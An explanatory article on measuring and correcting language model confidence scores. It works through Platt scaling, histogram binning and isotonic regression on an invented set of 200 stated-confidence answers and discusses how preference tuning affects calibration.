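# Platt scaling, histogram binning and isotonic regression applied to language model confidence

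## Confidence scores and what it means for them to be calibrated

A language model generates text one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and one of those tokens is added to the answer. People who use a model to sort support tickets, write code or answer questions often also want a number between 0 and 1 for how likely the answer is to be right. A company can use this number to send doubtful cases to a person and let the rest through. There are several ways to get such a number from a model, and most of them give values that are too high.

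Platt scaling, histogram binning and isotonic regression are three statistical methods for correcting a language model's confidence scores without retraining the model. Each method needs a calibration set, which is a batch of the model's answers that someone has marked right or wrong. The method uses this set to fit a calibration map, a function that takes a raw confidence score and returns an estimated probability that the answer is correct. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve, histogram binning assigns each range of scores the fraction of answers in that range that were correct, and isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases as the score rises.

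### The definition

A score is calibrated if, for every value p that it takes,

P(correct | score = p) = p.

When confidence scores are calibrated, 80% of the answers with a score of 0.8 are right. Calibration is a property of groups of answers, since a single answer is either right or wrong.

The probability in the definition is taken over some set of questions. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) stress how much calibration depends on that set in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. Suppose a model gives all its history and chemistry answers a confidence of 0.8, and gets 90% of the history questions right but only 70% of the chemistry questions. The score is perfectly calibrated on an equal mixture of the two subjects, but it is ten points too low on history alone and ten points too high on chemistry alone. A claim that a model is well calibrated must therefore specify which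 score and which questions it refers to.

### Two kinds of score

The first kind is the sequence likelihood, which is calculated from the probabilities of the tokens the model wrote. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, their product, 0.36, is the probability of that exact string. The product shrinks as answers get longer, so an answer with the same three probabilities repeated would score 0.13. Most users therefore average the token probabilities. In this example, the geometric mean, which is the cube root of the product, is 0.71 and the arithmetic mean is 0.73. Neither changes when the three probabilities are repeated. The two means differ more when one token has a low probability. For probabilities of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.10, the geometric mean is 0.46 and the arithmetic mean is 0.69. The arithmetic mean is thus more likely to hide a single doubtful token, which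 may be the one that determines whether the answer is right.

The answer to a multiple-choice question can be a single letter, whose probability is easy to interpret. Open questions are harder because the same answer can be worded in many ways. Nakkiran and colleagues point out that "Paris", "It's Paris" and a full sentence about the capital of France all mean the same thing, and the model divides its probability among them. Sampling many answers and taking the share that agree in meaning gives an estimate of that meaning's probability, but it requires many extra runs.

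Stated confidence, the second kind of score, is a number, such as 90%, that the model writes when asked how sure it is. It requires a few extra tokens and works with any model that can follow the request, though models tend to repeat the same few round numbers.

The scores a developer can use depend on the provider. Anyone who runs an open-weight model, one whose parameters are public, can read every token probability. Commercial interfaces provide less. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026) names OpenAI, Claude and Amazon's Bedrock as interfaces that return no token probabilities, which leaves stated confidence or repeated sampling. That is slightly too strong for OpenAI, whose developer guide *Using GPT-6* allows requests for token probabilities when the reasoning effort, a setting for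 how much the model reasons before answering, is "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna accept that setting. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not, and a second OpenAI guide lists GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol as also refusing it, so sequence likelihood is unavailable for the company's strongest models.

### Three measures on ten answers

Here are ten invented answers with their scores. The outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

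| Answer | Score | Outcome | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.04 |
| 6 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.04 |
| 7 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.64 |
| 8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.64 |
| 9 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.36 |

Six of the ten are right, so the base rate, the share of correct answers in the set, is 0.6.

**Expected calibration error (ECE)** is the average gap between confidence and accuracy over groups of answers with similar confidence, with each group weighted by its size. The four answers at 0.9 have an accuracy of 0.75, a gap of 0.15. The four at 0.8 have an accuracy of 0.5, a gap of 0.3, and the two at 0.6 have an accuracy of 0.5, a gap of 0.1. The ECE is 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.20. Real scores may all differ, so the analyst has to choose the groups. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident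 in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) divides the range from 0 to 1 into ten equal intervals. Other papers divide it differently, and some square the gaps, so ECE figures from two papers are seldom directly comparable.

**The Brier score** is the mean of the last column: 2.72 / 10 = 0.272. Lower is better, and it needs no groups.

**AUROC** is the chance that a random correct answer has a higher score than a random wrong one, with ties counting half. It depends only on the order of the scores, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Six correct and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. Each of the three correct answers at 0.9 ties with one wrong answer and beats the other three, for 3.5 points. The two correct answers at 0.8 get 2 points each, and the one at 0.6 gets half a point. The total is 15 points out of 24, so the AUROC is 0.625.

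If every score is replaced with 0.6, all the answers fall into one group whose confidence and accuracy are both 0.6, so the ECE is exactly zero. On new questions, the ECE would be the difference between 0.6 and the share answered correctly, which is close to zero if the questions are similar. All 24 pairs are ties, so the AUROC is 0.5, the same as for a coin toss. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) makes the same point with a system that guesses at random on yes-or-no questions and always reports 50%, which gives it a perfect ECE. Such a score is calibrated, but nobody can use it to pick out the answers worth checking.

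The Brier score of the constant is 0.24, which beats the model's own 0.272. To see why, split the Brier score into three parts, which is exact when every group holds a single score value:

0.272 = 0.047 − 0.015 + 0.240.

The 0.047 is the penalty for miscalibration, the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy. The 0.015 is a credit that measures how far the groups' accuracies spread around the base rate. The 0.240 is the base rate times one minus the base rate, so it depends only on how many answers were right. The constant has no penalty and no credit, while the model's scores have a small credit and a larger penalty because they are too high. A calibration map can remove the penalty but can't increase the credit, because it uses only the score and treats any two answers with the same score identically. Reports of a lower ECE after calibration should therefore include an AUROC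 or a Brier score.

### What preference tuning does to the scores

Developers first pretrain a chat model to predict the next token of existing text. In preference tuning, they then train it on human or automated judgements of which answers are better, using either reinforcement learning (often called RLHF, for reinforcement learning from human feedback) or direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse answers.

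Pretraining pushes a model towards calibration as a side effect. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the text that actually came next. Suppose that on some class of questions the model puts 0.7 on its favourite answer and 0.3 on a rival, but the favourite is right 60% of the time and the rival 40%. The average loss is −0.6 ln 0.7 − 0.4 ln 0.3 = 0.696. Lowering the favourite to 0.6 and raising the rival to 0.4 reduces the loss to 0.673, the minimum. Nakkiran and colleagues prove a general version: a model is calibrated exactly when raising or lowering the probability of its top answer, according to how confident it was, cannot reduce the loss. They assume rather than prove that pretraining finds these adjustments when they are easy to learn, though their experiments on question answering support the assumption.

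Training with rewards can make a model's token probabilities overconfident. Suppose a model chooses between two answers, and its favourite is right 60% of the time and the other 40%. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, and the model gives its favourite with probability p, the average reward is 0.6p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.4 + 0.2p, which is largest at p = 1. Training therefore pushes the token probability towards 1, although the answer is still right only 60% of the time. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting from the starting model, which keeps p below 1. Rewards affect stated confidence more directly, because the stated number is part of the text being graded. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Leng and colleagues that reward models, the automated graders in this training, often score confident answers higher whether or not they are correct. *Calibration as a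 First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) adds that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so developers who try to raise benchmark scores end up rewarding guesses.

A pair of plots in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gave early evidence that post-training can worsen calibration, and made the effect widely known. On part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, the probabilities that pretrained GPT-4 gave to the options A to D almost exactly matched how often those options were correct, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.007. After post-training, the ECE was 0.074, though accuracy on multiple-choice exams was about the same.

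In the same year, Tian and colleagues found that RLHF generally worsened the calibration of Llama-2-70B's token probabilities, and tested whether the model's stated confidence was better calibrated. The interfaces to ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude often hid token probabilities, so they estimated them from ten samples per question. For ChatGPT on trivia questions, the sampled probabilities had an ECE of 0.140 and the stated ones 0.068. On science exam questions, the difference was small (0.256 against 0.234) until they asked for four guesses with a probability for each, which lowered the ECE of the stated probabilities to 0.065. For Claude 1 on the science questions, stated confidence with a single guess had a higher ECE than the sampled probabilities, 0.265 against 0.216. Asking for stated confidence therefore often improved calibration in the models of 2023.

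For current practice the more useful measurement is that of Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, who ran six open-weight models on MMLU in their pretrained and their tuned, chat-formatted versions. Accuracy rose in all six. ECE rose too, for both kinds of score:

| Model | Token probability, before | after | Stated percentage, before | after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.35 | 0.51 |
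| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.41 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.71 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.68 |

The chat format accounts for only about 2.7 points of the average 15.8-point rise in the token columns. After tuning, the stated percentages have a higher ECE than Tian and colleagues found on trivia and science questions, partly because of the experiment's design. The experimenters had each model rate all four options in turn, three of which are always wrong, so a model that tends to give any option a high rating will be overconfident on those three. Tian and colleagues scored only the answer the model had picked.

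Tuned models have usually also been through supervised fine-tuning, which trains them to imitate example answers under the same logarithmic penalty as pretraining. If the argument from the reward is right, that stage should do little harm to calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three relatives of Mistral-7B: the pretrained model, a version with supervised fine-tuning, and a version that also had DPO. Only the DPO model was badly miscalibrated. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports the same ordering for versions of Qwen3-4B trained on identical data, with both reinforcement learning and DPO harming calibration. Its DPO run was rather artificial, since the "worse" answers were random wrong labels or empty strings.

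Tuning does not always worsen calibration. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) compared eight pretrained models with their tuned versions on classifying 500 requests by purpose, using a sequence-level likelihood as the confidence score. Calibration worsened in five models and improved in three, including Qwen2.5-3B, whose expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.220 to 0.085. Pretrained models may do such a task badly without worked examples in the prompt, which would leave tuning a lot of room to improve them.

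Whether a model's stated confidence or its token probability is better calibrated can depend on the prompt. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) tested five open models on four question sets. They kept the answers, stated confidences and correctness labels fixed, and changed only the text before the answer when measuring its token probability. The gap in expected calibration error between the two scores moved by 0.287, compared with an average gap of 0.304, and in 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, the better score became the worse one. Most of the change came from the wording of the instruction. Anyone who fits a calibration map to token probabilities therefore has to collect them with the prompt they will use afterwards, because rewording the instruction can change the score for the same answer.

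## How the three maps are fitted: 200 stated percentages worked by hand

Stated percentages are easy to work through by hand because a model uses only a few different values, so the whole calibration set fits into one small table. In this invented example, a model has answered 200 questions and written a percentage after each answer, and a person has marked each answer right or wrong. The counts are below.

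| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20 | 11 | 0.550 |
| 90% | 60 | 39 | 0.650 |
| 95% | 80 | 50 | 0.625 |
| 100% | 40 | 32 | 0.800 |

The mean stated confidence is 0.93 and the accuracy is 0.66. Stated confidence exceeds accuracy at every level, so the ECE, with each level as its own group, equals the difference, 0.27. The Brier score is 0.294, worse than the 0.224 that a constant 0.66 would get. The AUROC is 0.569, so the percentages carry a little information about which answers are correct, most of it in the answers at 100%.

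Two features of the table cause nearly all the difficulties below. First, the answers at 95% were right slightly less often than those at 90%. The 2.5-point gap has a standard error of about 8 points, so it could easily be chance, but every fitting method has to handle it. Second, a fifth of the answers have a stated confidence of 100%, which Platt scaling cannot use without adjustment.

### Platt scaling

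Platt scaling, the oldest of the three methods, was developed for support vector machines. A support vector machine sorts examples into two classes by computing a signed number f for each one. The sign gives the class, and a large absolute value means that the example lies far from the boundary between the classes. Because f is not a probability, Platt (1999) proposed training the machine as usual and then fitting a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, that converts f into one. The alternative was to train a classifier on a likelihood score from the start, but such a classifier has to keep far more of its training examples to make a prediction.

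For a score x, the curve is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ax + b))).

The slope a sets how steeply the output rises with the score, and b shifts the curve. *A Note on Platt's Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines*, by Lin, Lin and Weng, gives the formula with the opposite signs, as 1 / (1 + exp(Af + B)). In software that follows this convention, A is negative when the curve rises with the score.

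The fit picks a and b by maximum likelihood, which means minimising

−Σ [y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)],

where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This is the same logarithmic penalty that pretraining applies to tokens.

The log-odds of a stated confidence c, ln(c / (1 − c)), are a better input to the curve than the raw proportion c. Like the output of a support vector machine, log-odds run from minus infinity to plus infinity. With log-odds as the input, a = 1 and b = 0 return every confidence unchanged. No sigmoid of the raw proportion does that, so Platt scaling on raw proportions would distort a score that was already calibrated. Fixing b at 0 and fitting only a gives temperature scaling with temperature 1/a, which can never move a confidence across 50%.

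On the 200 answers, the raw input also fits the top level badly. It gives outputs of 0.521, 0.631, 0.682 and 0.729 for the four levels, although 80% of the answers at 100% were right. On the raw scale, the steps from 90% to 95% and from 95% to 100% are equal, so the curve can't rise much between 95% and 100%.

The log-odds are 1.386 at 80%, 2.197 at 90% and 2.944 at 95%, but they are infinite at 100%, where the formula divides by zero. The usual fix is clipping, which replaces every confidence above some ceiling with the ceiling itself. A ceiling of 0.99 gives the 100% answers log-odds of 4.595, and a ceiling of 0.999 gives them 6.907.

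With the ceiling at 0.99, the fit takes a few steps of Newton's method. Start from a constant output equal to the accuracy, so that a = 0 and b = ln(0.66 / 0.34) = 0.663. The mean log-odds of the 200 answers are 2.895, and the sum of their squared distances from that mean is 190.5. The first step sets the slope to

a = Σ x(y − 0.66) / (0.66 × 0.34 × 190.5) = 13.12 / 42.8 = 0.307,

and the intercept to 0.663 − 0.307 × 2.895 = −0.225. Further steps settle at a = 0.322 and b = −0.252. For a stated 90%, for example, ax + b is then 0.322 × 2.197 − 0.252 = 0.455, and the output is 1 / (1 + exp(−0.455)) = 0.612.

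At the minimum, Σ(y − p) and Σx(y − p) are both zero. The first condition makes the average output equal the accuracy, 0.66, which removes the overall overconfidence on the calibration set. The second makes the errors balance when weighted by the log-odds. Errors remain at individual levels. The curve predicts 36.7 right answers at 90%, where there were 39, and 53.4 at 95%, where there were 50, because a two-parameter curve that always rises cannot follow a dip in accuracy.

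The ceiling matters more than it seems to. Khan and Misri (2026), in *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, publish short code for all three maps, and their Platt routine clips at 0.9999. The outputs for the three ceilings are:

| Stated confidence | Accuracy | Ceiling 0.99 | Ceiling 0.999 | Ceiling 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.550 | 0.548 | 0.577 | 0.592 |
| 90% | 0.650 | 0.612 | 0.614 | 0.617 |
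| 95% | 0.625 | 0.667 | 0.647 | 0.640 |
| 100% | 0.800 | 0.773 | 0.795 | 0.799 |
| Slope a | | 0.322 | 0.189 | 0.129 |
| Intercept b | | −0.252 | 0.050 | 0.193 |

A higher ceiling moves the 100% answers further right along the x axis. The curve still has to reach about 0.8 there, so it rises more slowly, and the outputs for the lower levels move closer together. The gap between the outputs for 80% and 95% shrinks from twelve points to seven and then to five, even though the ceiling is applied only to the 100% answers. The largest change in this set is 4.4 points, at 80%, which is small compared with the 11-point standard error of the accuracy there, estimated from twenty answers.

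Applying the curve with a different ceiling from the one used to fit it causes a much larger error. If one program fits the curve with a ceiling of 0.99 and another applies it with a ceiling of 0.9999, a stated 100% becomes 0.938 instead of 0.773. The ceiling is in effect a third parameter, so a developer has to store it with a and b.

Khan and Misri met the same problem with temperature scaling on real data. Their model, Laya, reads a text and a list of options and returns a probability for each option. They logged the probabilities to four decimals, so many were recorded as exactly zero and had to be replaced with a small floor before taking logarithms. For questions with eleven or more options, the best temperature was 4.20 with a floor of one in a billion, 2.84 with one in a million and 2.25 with one in twenty thousand. The calibration error after correction hardly changed with the floor.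 The fitted parameters of such a map are therefore hard to interpret when many scores are at the extremes, even if its outputs are usable. Logging unrounded scores avoids the problem for token probabilities, but not for stated percentages, because a model that writes "100%" gives no further decimals.

Platt also replaced the labels 1 and 0 with slightly softer targets. If N₊ answers are right and N₋ are wrong, the targets are

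(N₊ + 1) / (N₊ + 2) for a right answer and 1 / (N₋ + 2) for a wrong one.

*Probability Calibration Trees* explains that these values follow from applying Bayes' rule to new data with a uniform prior over the labels. With 132 right and 68 wrong answers, the targets are 133/134 = 0.993 and 1/70 = 0.014. Using these targets changes the outputs with the 0.99 ceiling by at most 0.003.

Softened targets matter a great deal when there are few answers. Suppose there are five, three stated at 90% that are all right and two stated at 80% that are both wrong. With labels of 1 and 0, a steeper curve always improves the likelihood, so the slope grows without limit and the fitted curve jumps from 0 to 1 somewhere between 80% and 90%. The softened targets are 4/5 and 1/4. Two parameters can match two levels exactly, so the fit gives 0.80 at 90% and 0.25 at 80%, with a finite slope of 3.06. Both estimates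 are still bold given only five answers, but they leave room for error.

Khan and Misri keep the plain labels and instead guard against the runaway slope by limiting the size of each Newton step and adding a weak penalty that pulls a towards 1 and b towards 0. Without the step limit, the slope for one group of questions reached almost 80,000, and the calibration error averaged over groups was 0.139, compared with 0.078 with the limit.

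Apart from such cases, the fit is easy. Lin and colleagues prove that the function to minimise is convex, so a search cannot get stuck in a false minimum. They also prove that the best a and b are unique unless all the scores are equal. If a model writes 95% after every answer, for example, many pairs of a and b fit equally well, and all of them return the base rate.

Lin and colleagues also found that Platt's published pseudocode miscalculated the quantity to be minimised and could overflow. After they corrected the first fault, the code still averaged 589 overflow errors per problem on 110 problems built from one data set, while their own version produced none. LIBSVM, a widely used library for support vector machines, has included their version since release 2.6.

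### Histogram binning

Instead of fitting a curve, histogram binning divides the scores into ranges, called bins, and gives every answer the accuracy of its bin. In 2001, Zadrozny and Elkan used this method in *Obtaining calibrated probability estimates from decision trees and naive Bayesian classifiers* to predict who would give to a charity. A letter cost $0.68 to send, so it was worth writing to someone only if the probability of a gift times its likely size was more than $0.68. That decision required accurate probabilities, but one of their classifiers ranked people well while giving scores much too close to 0 or 1. They sorted the training examples by score, cut the list into ten bins of equal size, and used the share of donors in each bin as the new probability. They had to keep the number of bins small so that each bin had enough examples to give a reliable share.

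Many later versions use bins of equal width instead. With ten bins, the boundaries are at 0.1, 0.2 and so on, and the result for the 200 answers depends on which bin includes a score exactly on a boundary. If the lower bin does, 80% and 90% each have a bin to themselves and 95% shares one with 100%. That shared bin holds 120 answers, 82 of them right, so both levels get 0.683. If the upper bin does, 90% joins them, and all three levels get 121/180 = 0.672. The rule would hardly matter with continuous scores, since few would lie on a boundary, but language models tend to state round percentages such as 80% and 90%, which do.

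On the calibration set, the ECE is zero under either rule because every answer gets the accuracy of its own bin. But the first version loses the most useful distinction in the table, since it puts the answers at 100% in a bin with less accurate ones. Suppose a company skips review for answers whose probability of being right is at least 0.75. The answers at 100% meet that standard, with an accuracy of 0.80, but binning gives them a score of 0.683, so a person has to review all of them.

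ECE can be zero despite such a loss, as it was for the constant score of 0.6. *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (Feng, Qian and Tang, 2025) gives an example of a slightly miscalibrated rain forecast that is at least as useful for every decision as a perfectly calibrated constant forecast.

Bins that hold equal numbers of scores adapt to where the scores are. *Making Heads and Tails of Models with Marginal Calibration for Sparse Tagsets* (Kranzlein, Liu and Schneider, 2021) recommends them for models that label words with one of several hundred tags. More than 98% of those models' scores were below 0.0001, so bins of equal width would have put nearly all the scores into one bin.

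Bunched percentages can also leave a bin empty. To make four bins of 50 answers, we sort the 200 by stated confidence and cut after the 50th, 100th and 150th. The first 20 answers are at 80% or below, the next 60 at 90% and the next 80 at 95%, so the cut points are 90%, 95% and 95%. The bin between the second and third cut points is empty because they are the same value.

With the same data and number of bins, the map again depends on which bin takes a score equal to a cut point. Khan and Misri's code puts it in the bin above, so the 95% and 100% answers share a bin and the map is the same as with ten equal-width bins: 0.550, 0.650, 0.683 and 0.683. Under the opposite rule, 80% and 90% share a bin with an accuracy of 50/80, 95% has its own bin, also with an accuracy of 50/80, and 100% has its own bin with an accuracy of 0.800. The map is then 0.625 for the first three levels and 0.800 for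 the last.

Cutting the sorted list into bins of exactly 50, as in the 2001 method, doesn't help because it splits the answers at 95% across three bins. The second bin would hold thirty answers at 90% and twenty at 95%, the third would hold only answers at 95%, and the fourth would hold ten at 95% and forty at 100%. Each 95% answer's bin would depend on its order in the file, and a new answer at 95% would belong to all three bins. Some systems break these ties at random.

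Using more bins can remove the problem. Khan and Misri use eight by default. On the 200 answers, eight bins put three cut points on 90%, three on 95% and one on 100%. Four bins are empty and each of the four levels has its own bin, so the map returns the accuracies in the first table, including the dip from 0.650 to 0.625. For a score with so few distinct levels, one bin per level is the obvious choice, as long as each level has enough labelled answers.

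### Isotonic regression

A developer may believe that a higher stated confidence never makes an answer less likely to be right, without believing that the relation has the shape of a sigmoid. Isotonic regression uses only that assumption. Zadrozny and Elkan (2002), in *Transforming classifier scores into accurate multiclass probability estimates*, introduced it as a calibration method; the algorithm that computes it dates from 1955. With the scores in increasing order, it finds outputs r that minimise the squared error

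Σ (y − r)² subject to r₁ ≤ r₂ ≤ … ≤ rₙ.

Isotonic regression doesn't require choosing the number of bins or their edges. Fawcett and Niculescu-Mizil (2007) note in *PAV and the ROC convex hull* that the same outputs also minimise the logarithmic penalty, so isotonic regression is the maximum-likelihood fit among all maps that never decrease.

The algorithm is called pool-adjacent-violators. It starts with groups of answers in order of score, with equal-scored answers in the same group. It then merges a neighbouring pair in which the lower-scored group has the higher accuracy, and repeats this until no such pair is left. On the 200 answers, it runs as follows.

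1. The starting groups are 11/20 = 0.550, 39/60 = 0.650, 50/80 = 0.625 and 32/40 = 0.800.
2. The first pair is in order, since 0.550 is below 0.650.
3. The second pair is a violation, since 0.650 is above 0.625. The two groups merge into one with (39 + 50) / (60 + 80) = 89/140 = 0.636.
4. The merged group may now clash with the one below it, so the algorithm looks back. 0.550 is below 0.636, and nothing changes.
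5. The last pair is in order, since 0.636 is below 0.800, and the algorithm stops.

The isotonic map gives 0.550 for 80%, 0.636 for both 90% and 95%, and 0.800 for 100%. Without the constraint that outputs can't fall as stated confidence rises, the best outputs for 90% and 95% would be their own accuracies. The constraint rules this out because accuracy is higher at 90% than at 95%. Since squared error is convex, the best permitted outputs for the two levels are equal, and the best shared value is the fraction correct among their 140 answers, 0.636.

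The look back in step 4 can change the fit. If 13 of the 20 answers at 80% had been right, both levels in the first pair would have had an accuracy of 0.650, and the pair would have passed. The merger in step 3 would then have produced a group at 0.636, below its lower neighbour, so all three levels would have been merged into one group at 102/160 = 0.638.

Pooling equal scores first is just as necessary. If the algorithm instead starts with every answer in its own group, the outputs can depend on the order of the file. For example, the file might list the wrong answers before the right ones within each level. The 32 right answers at 100% then come last, so no later answer can violate the order, and they keep an output of 1.0. The eight wrong answers at 100% merge with the fifty right ones at 95%, for an output of 50/58 = 0.862. A stated 100% now has two outputs, and neither is near the true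 0.800. Khan and Misri pool tied confidences before anything else.

In *Classifier Calibration with ROC-Regularized Isotonic Regression*, Berta, Bach and Jordan (2024) describe isotonic regression as binning with edges determined by the data, and prove that its calibration error is exactly zero on the answers used for fitting. As with histogram binning, this result follows from the method itself and is not evidence that the map will work on new answers.

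### Percentages that the calibration set lacks

New answers may have a stated confidence that never occurred among the 200, such as 70%, 97% or 99%. The maps differ more on these levels than on those they were fitted to.

| New stated confidence | Platt, ceiling 0.99 | Platt, ceiling 0.999 | Ten equal-width bins | Isotonic, steps | Isotonic, interpolated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.505 | 0.552 | empty bin | 0.550 | 0.550 |
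| 97% | 0.704 | 0.670 | 0.683 | 0.800 | 0.701 |
| 99% | 0.773 | 0.715 | 0.683 | 0.800 | 0.767 |

Platt scaling gives an output for every value, but even a minor choice such as the ceiling changes the output for 99% by almost six points. The histogram has no data for 70%. Khan and Misri fill an empty bin with the overall accuracy. Here that would give 70% an output of 0.66, which is higher than the 0.55 for 80%.

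Isotonic regression determines outputs only at the scores in the calibration set, so an implementation also needs a rule for the scores between them. Khan and Misri's code extends each step down to the level below, which gives 97% the same 0.800 as 100%. The version Kranzlein and colleagues describe draws straight lines between the levels, which gives 0.701 for 97%. No labelled answers support either value. For stated percentages, the straight line is the more cautious choice, since the model could have written 100% but wrote 97%.

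### What the maps do to the ranking

A calibration map can preserve the order of the answers, create ties between them or reverse their order. A strictly increasing map g, which always gives a higher output for a higher score, preserves the order. For any right answer i and any wrong answer j, with scores sᵢ and sⱼ, if sᵢ > sⱼ, then g(sᵢ) > g(sⱼ). If the scores are equal, so are the outputs, and if sᵢ < sⱼ, then g(sᵢ) < g(sⱼ). Every pair keeps its order or its tie, so the map cannot change the AUROC or the set of answers that a company accepts when it takes the top 50.

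Log-odds increase strictly with confidence, and the sigmoid increases strictly with its input. Platt scaling therefore preserves the ranking whenever its slope is positive, except that clipping ties all scores above the ceiling. Clipping creates no new ties among the 200 answers because none has a value between 99% and 100%.

In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, Alves and Vermeersch (2026) trained a small classifier to predict from the internal state of a two-billion-parameter Gemma model whether the model's answer was right. Nearly all the questions came from one reading-comprehension data set. Platt scaling lowered the classifier's ECE from 0.22 to 0.006 and its Brier score from 0.16 to 0.09, but did not improve its AUROC, which stayed at 0.88.

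The model also stated a score for its own answers, using only 8 distinct values across 10,705 answers. These scores had an AUROC of 0.57. After Platt scaling, their ECE was at most 0.02, as low as that of much better scores, but their Brier score was still 0.15, compared with 0.16 for always predicting the base rate. The improvement was small because the stated scores held little information about which answers were right, and an increasing map cannot add more.

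The other methods change the ranking. The table below shows the effect of each map on the same 200 answers it was fitted to, which favours the flexible maps.

| Map | 80% | 90% | 95% | 100% | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (stated confidence) | 0.800 | 0.900 | 0.950 | 1.000 | 0.569 | 0.294 |
| Platt, ceiling 0.99 | 0.548 | 0.612 | 0.667 | 0.773 | 0.569 | 0.220 |
| Platt, ceiling 0.999 | 0.577 | 0.614 | 0.647 | 0.795 | 0.569 | 0.219 |
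| Ten equal-width bins | 0.550 | 0.650 | 0.683 | 0.683 | 0.538 | 0.223 |
| One bin per level | 0.550 | 0.650 | 0.625 | 0.800 | 0.582 | 0.219 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.550 | 0.636 | 0.636 | 0.800 | 0.576 | 0.219 |

Equal-width binning puts the 95% and 100% answers in the same bin, which gives them the same score. Among pairs of one 95% and one 100% answer where one is right and the other wrong, the right answer had the higher score in 960 pairs and the lower score in 400. After binning, all 1,360 pairs are ties and each counts as half, so the AUROC falls.

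Histogram binning with one bin per stated level ranks the 90% answers above the 95% answers, because the 90% answers were correct slightly more often in the calibration set. This swap raises the AUROC on that set. On new answers, it helps if the difference is real and hurts if the difference was chance. The gap is a third of a standard error, which is too small to justify the swap.

Isotonic regression ties the groups whose order is doubtful, but it can't put a lower-scored answer above a higher-scored one. Its ranking matches the original only where no groups merge, though Kranzlein and colleagues write that it always does.

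Such ties never lower the AUROC on the calibration set. The AUROC is the area under the ROC curve, which plots the share of right answers accepted against the share of wrong ones as we accept the answers at 100%, then add those at 95%, 90% and 80%. If accuracy always rose with the score, the curve would get flatter from left to right. The slopes of its four segments are 2.06, 0.86, 0.96 and 0.63, so it has a dent where the 95% segment meets the 90% one. Merging the two levels replaces both segments with one straight line of slope 0.90, which passes above the dent and so increases the area.

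Fawcett and Niculescu-Mizil prove that this happens in general. The ROC curve after isotonic regression is the convex hull of the original, the outline of a string pulled tight over the curve. The hull's slope also gives the output, because multiplying it by the ratio of right to wrong answers gives the odds that an answer is right. Here, a slope of 0.90 times 132/68 gives odds of 89 to 51, which is the 0.636 from before. The result is guaranteed only for the answers used in fitting, not for new ones. If the model's 95% answers really are right more often than its 90% answers, giving both the same output loses that difference.

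Platt scaling can do worse than any of these, because the fitted slope can be negative. Suppose the calibration set had contained only the 140 answers at 90% and 95%. Two parameters fit two levels exactly, so the curve passes through 0.650 and 0.625, with a slope of −0.145. It maps a stated 80% to 0.676 and a stated 100% to 0.568. Applied to all 200 answers, the map reverses the order of every untied pair, so the AUROC becomes 1 − 0.569 = 0.431. The Brier score is 0.231, which is worse than a constant prediction would get. A company that reviewed the lowest-scored answers first would start with the model's best answers.

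A negative slope can be correct if a model really is less accurate when it states more confidence, and reversing the order is then an improvement. But a gap of 2.5 points is far too little evidence of that. Restricting a to zero or above is therefore safer, and the fit to these 140 answers would then return 0.636 at every confidence level. Isotonic regression gives the same constant without an added restriction, because it merges levels that are out of order.

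## Sorting support tickets: how many labelled answers each map needs

The main drawback of flexible maps such as histogram binning and isotonic regression is that they also fit chance differences that will not recur in new answers. Scoring the maps on the same 200 answers used to fit them hides this error. A larger calibration set reduces the error, but someone has to label every answer in it.

### What older classifiers needed

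The usual rule of thumb comes from *Predicting Good Probabilities With Supervised Learning* (Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana, 2005), which compared Platt scaling and isotonic regression for nine kinds of classifier on eight yes-or-no problems. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana fitted both methods on calibration sets that doubled in size from 32 to 8,192 cases, and measured the squared error on other cases. With small sets, Platt scaling did better for all nine classifiers. Isotonic regression caught up between 200 and 1,000 cases, depending on the classifier, and was always as good or better from 1,000 on.

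The shape of the error also mattered. Isotonic regression at best matched Platt scaling for support vector machines and boosted trees, whose errors follow a sigmoid. It overtook Platt scaling for naive Bayes, which pushes its scores towards 0 and 1 and so needs a different correction. Some classifiers, including the small neural networks of the time, were well calibrated from the start. For those, fitting a map on a small calibration set made the probabilities worse, because there was little error to remove and the map added some of its own.

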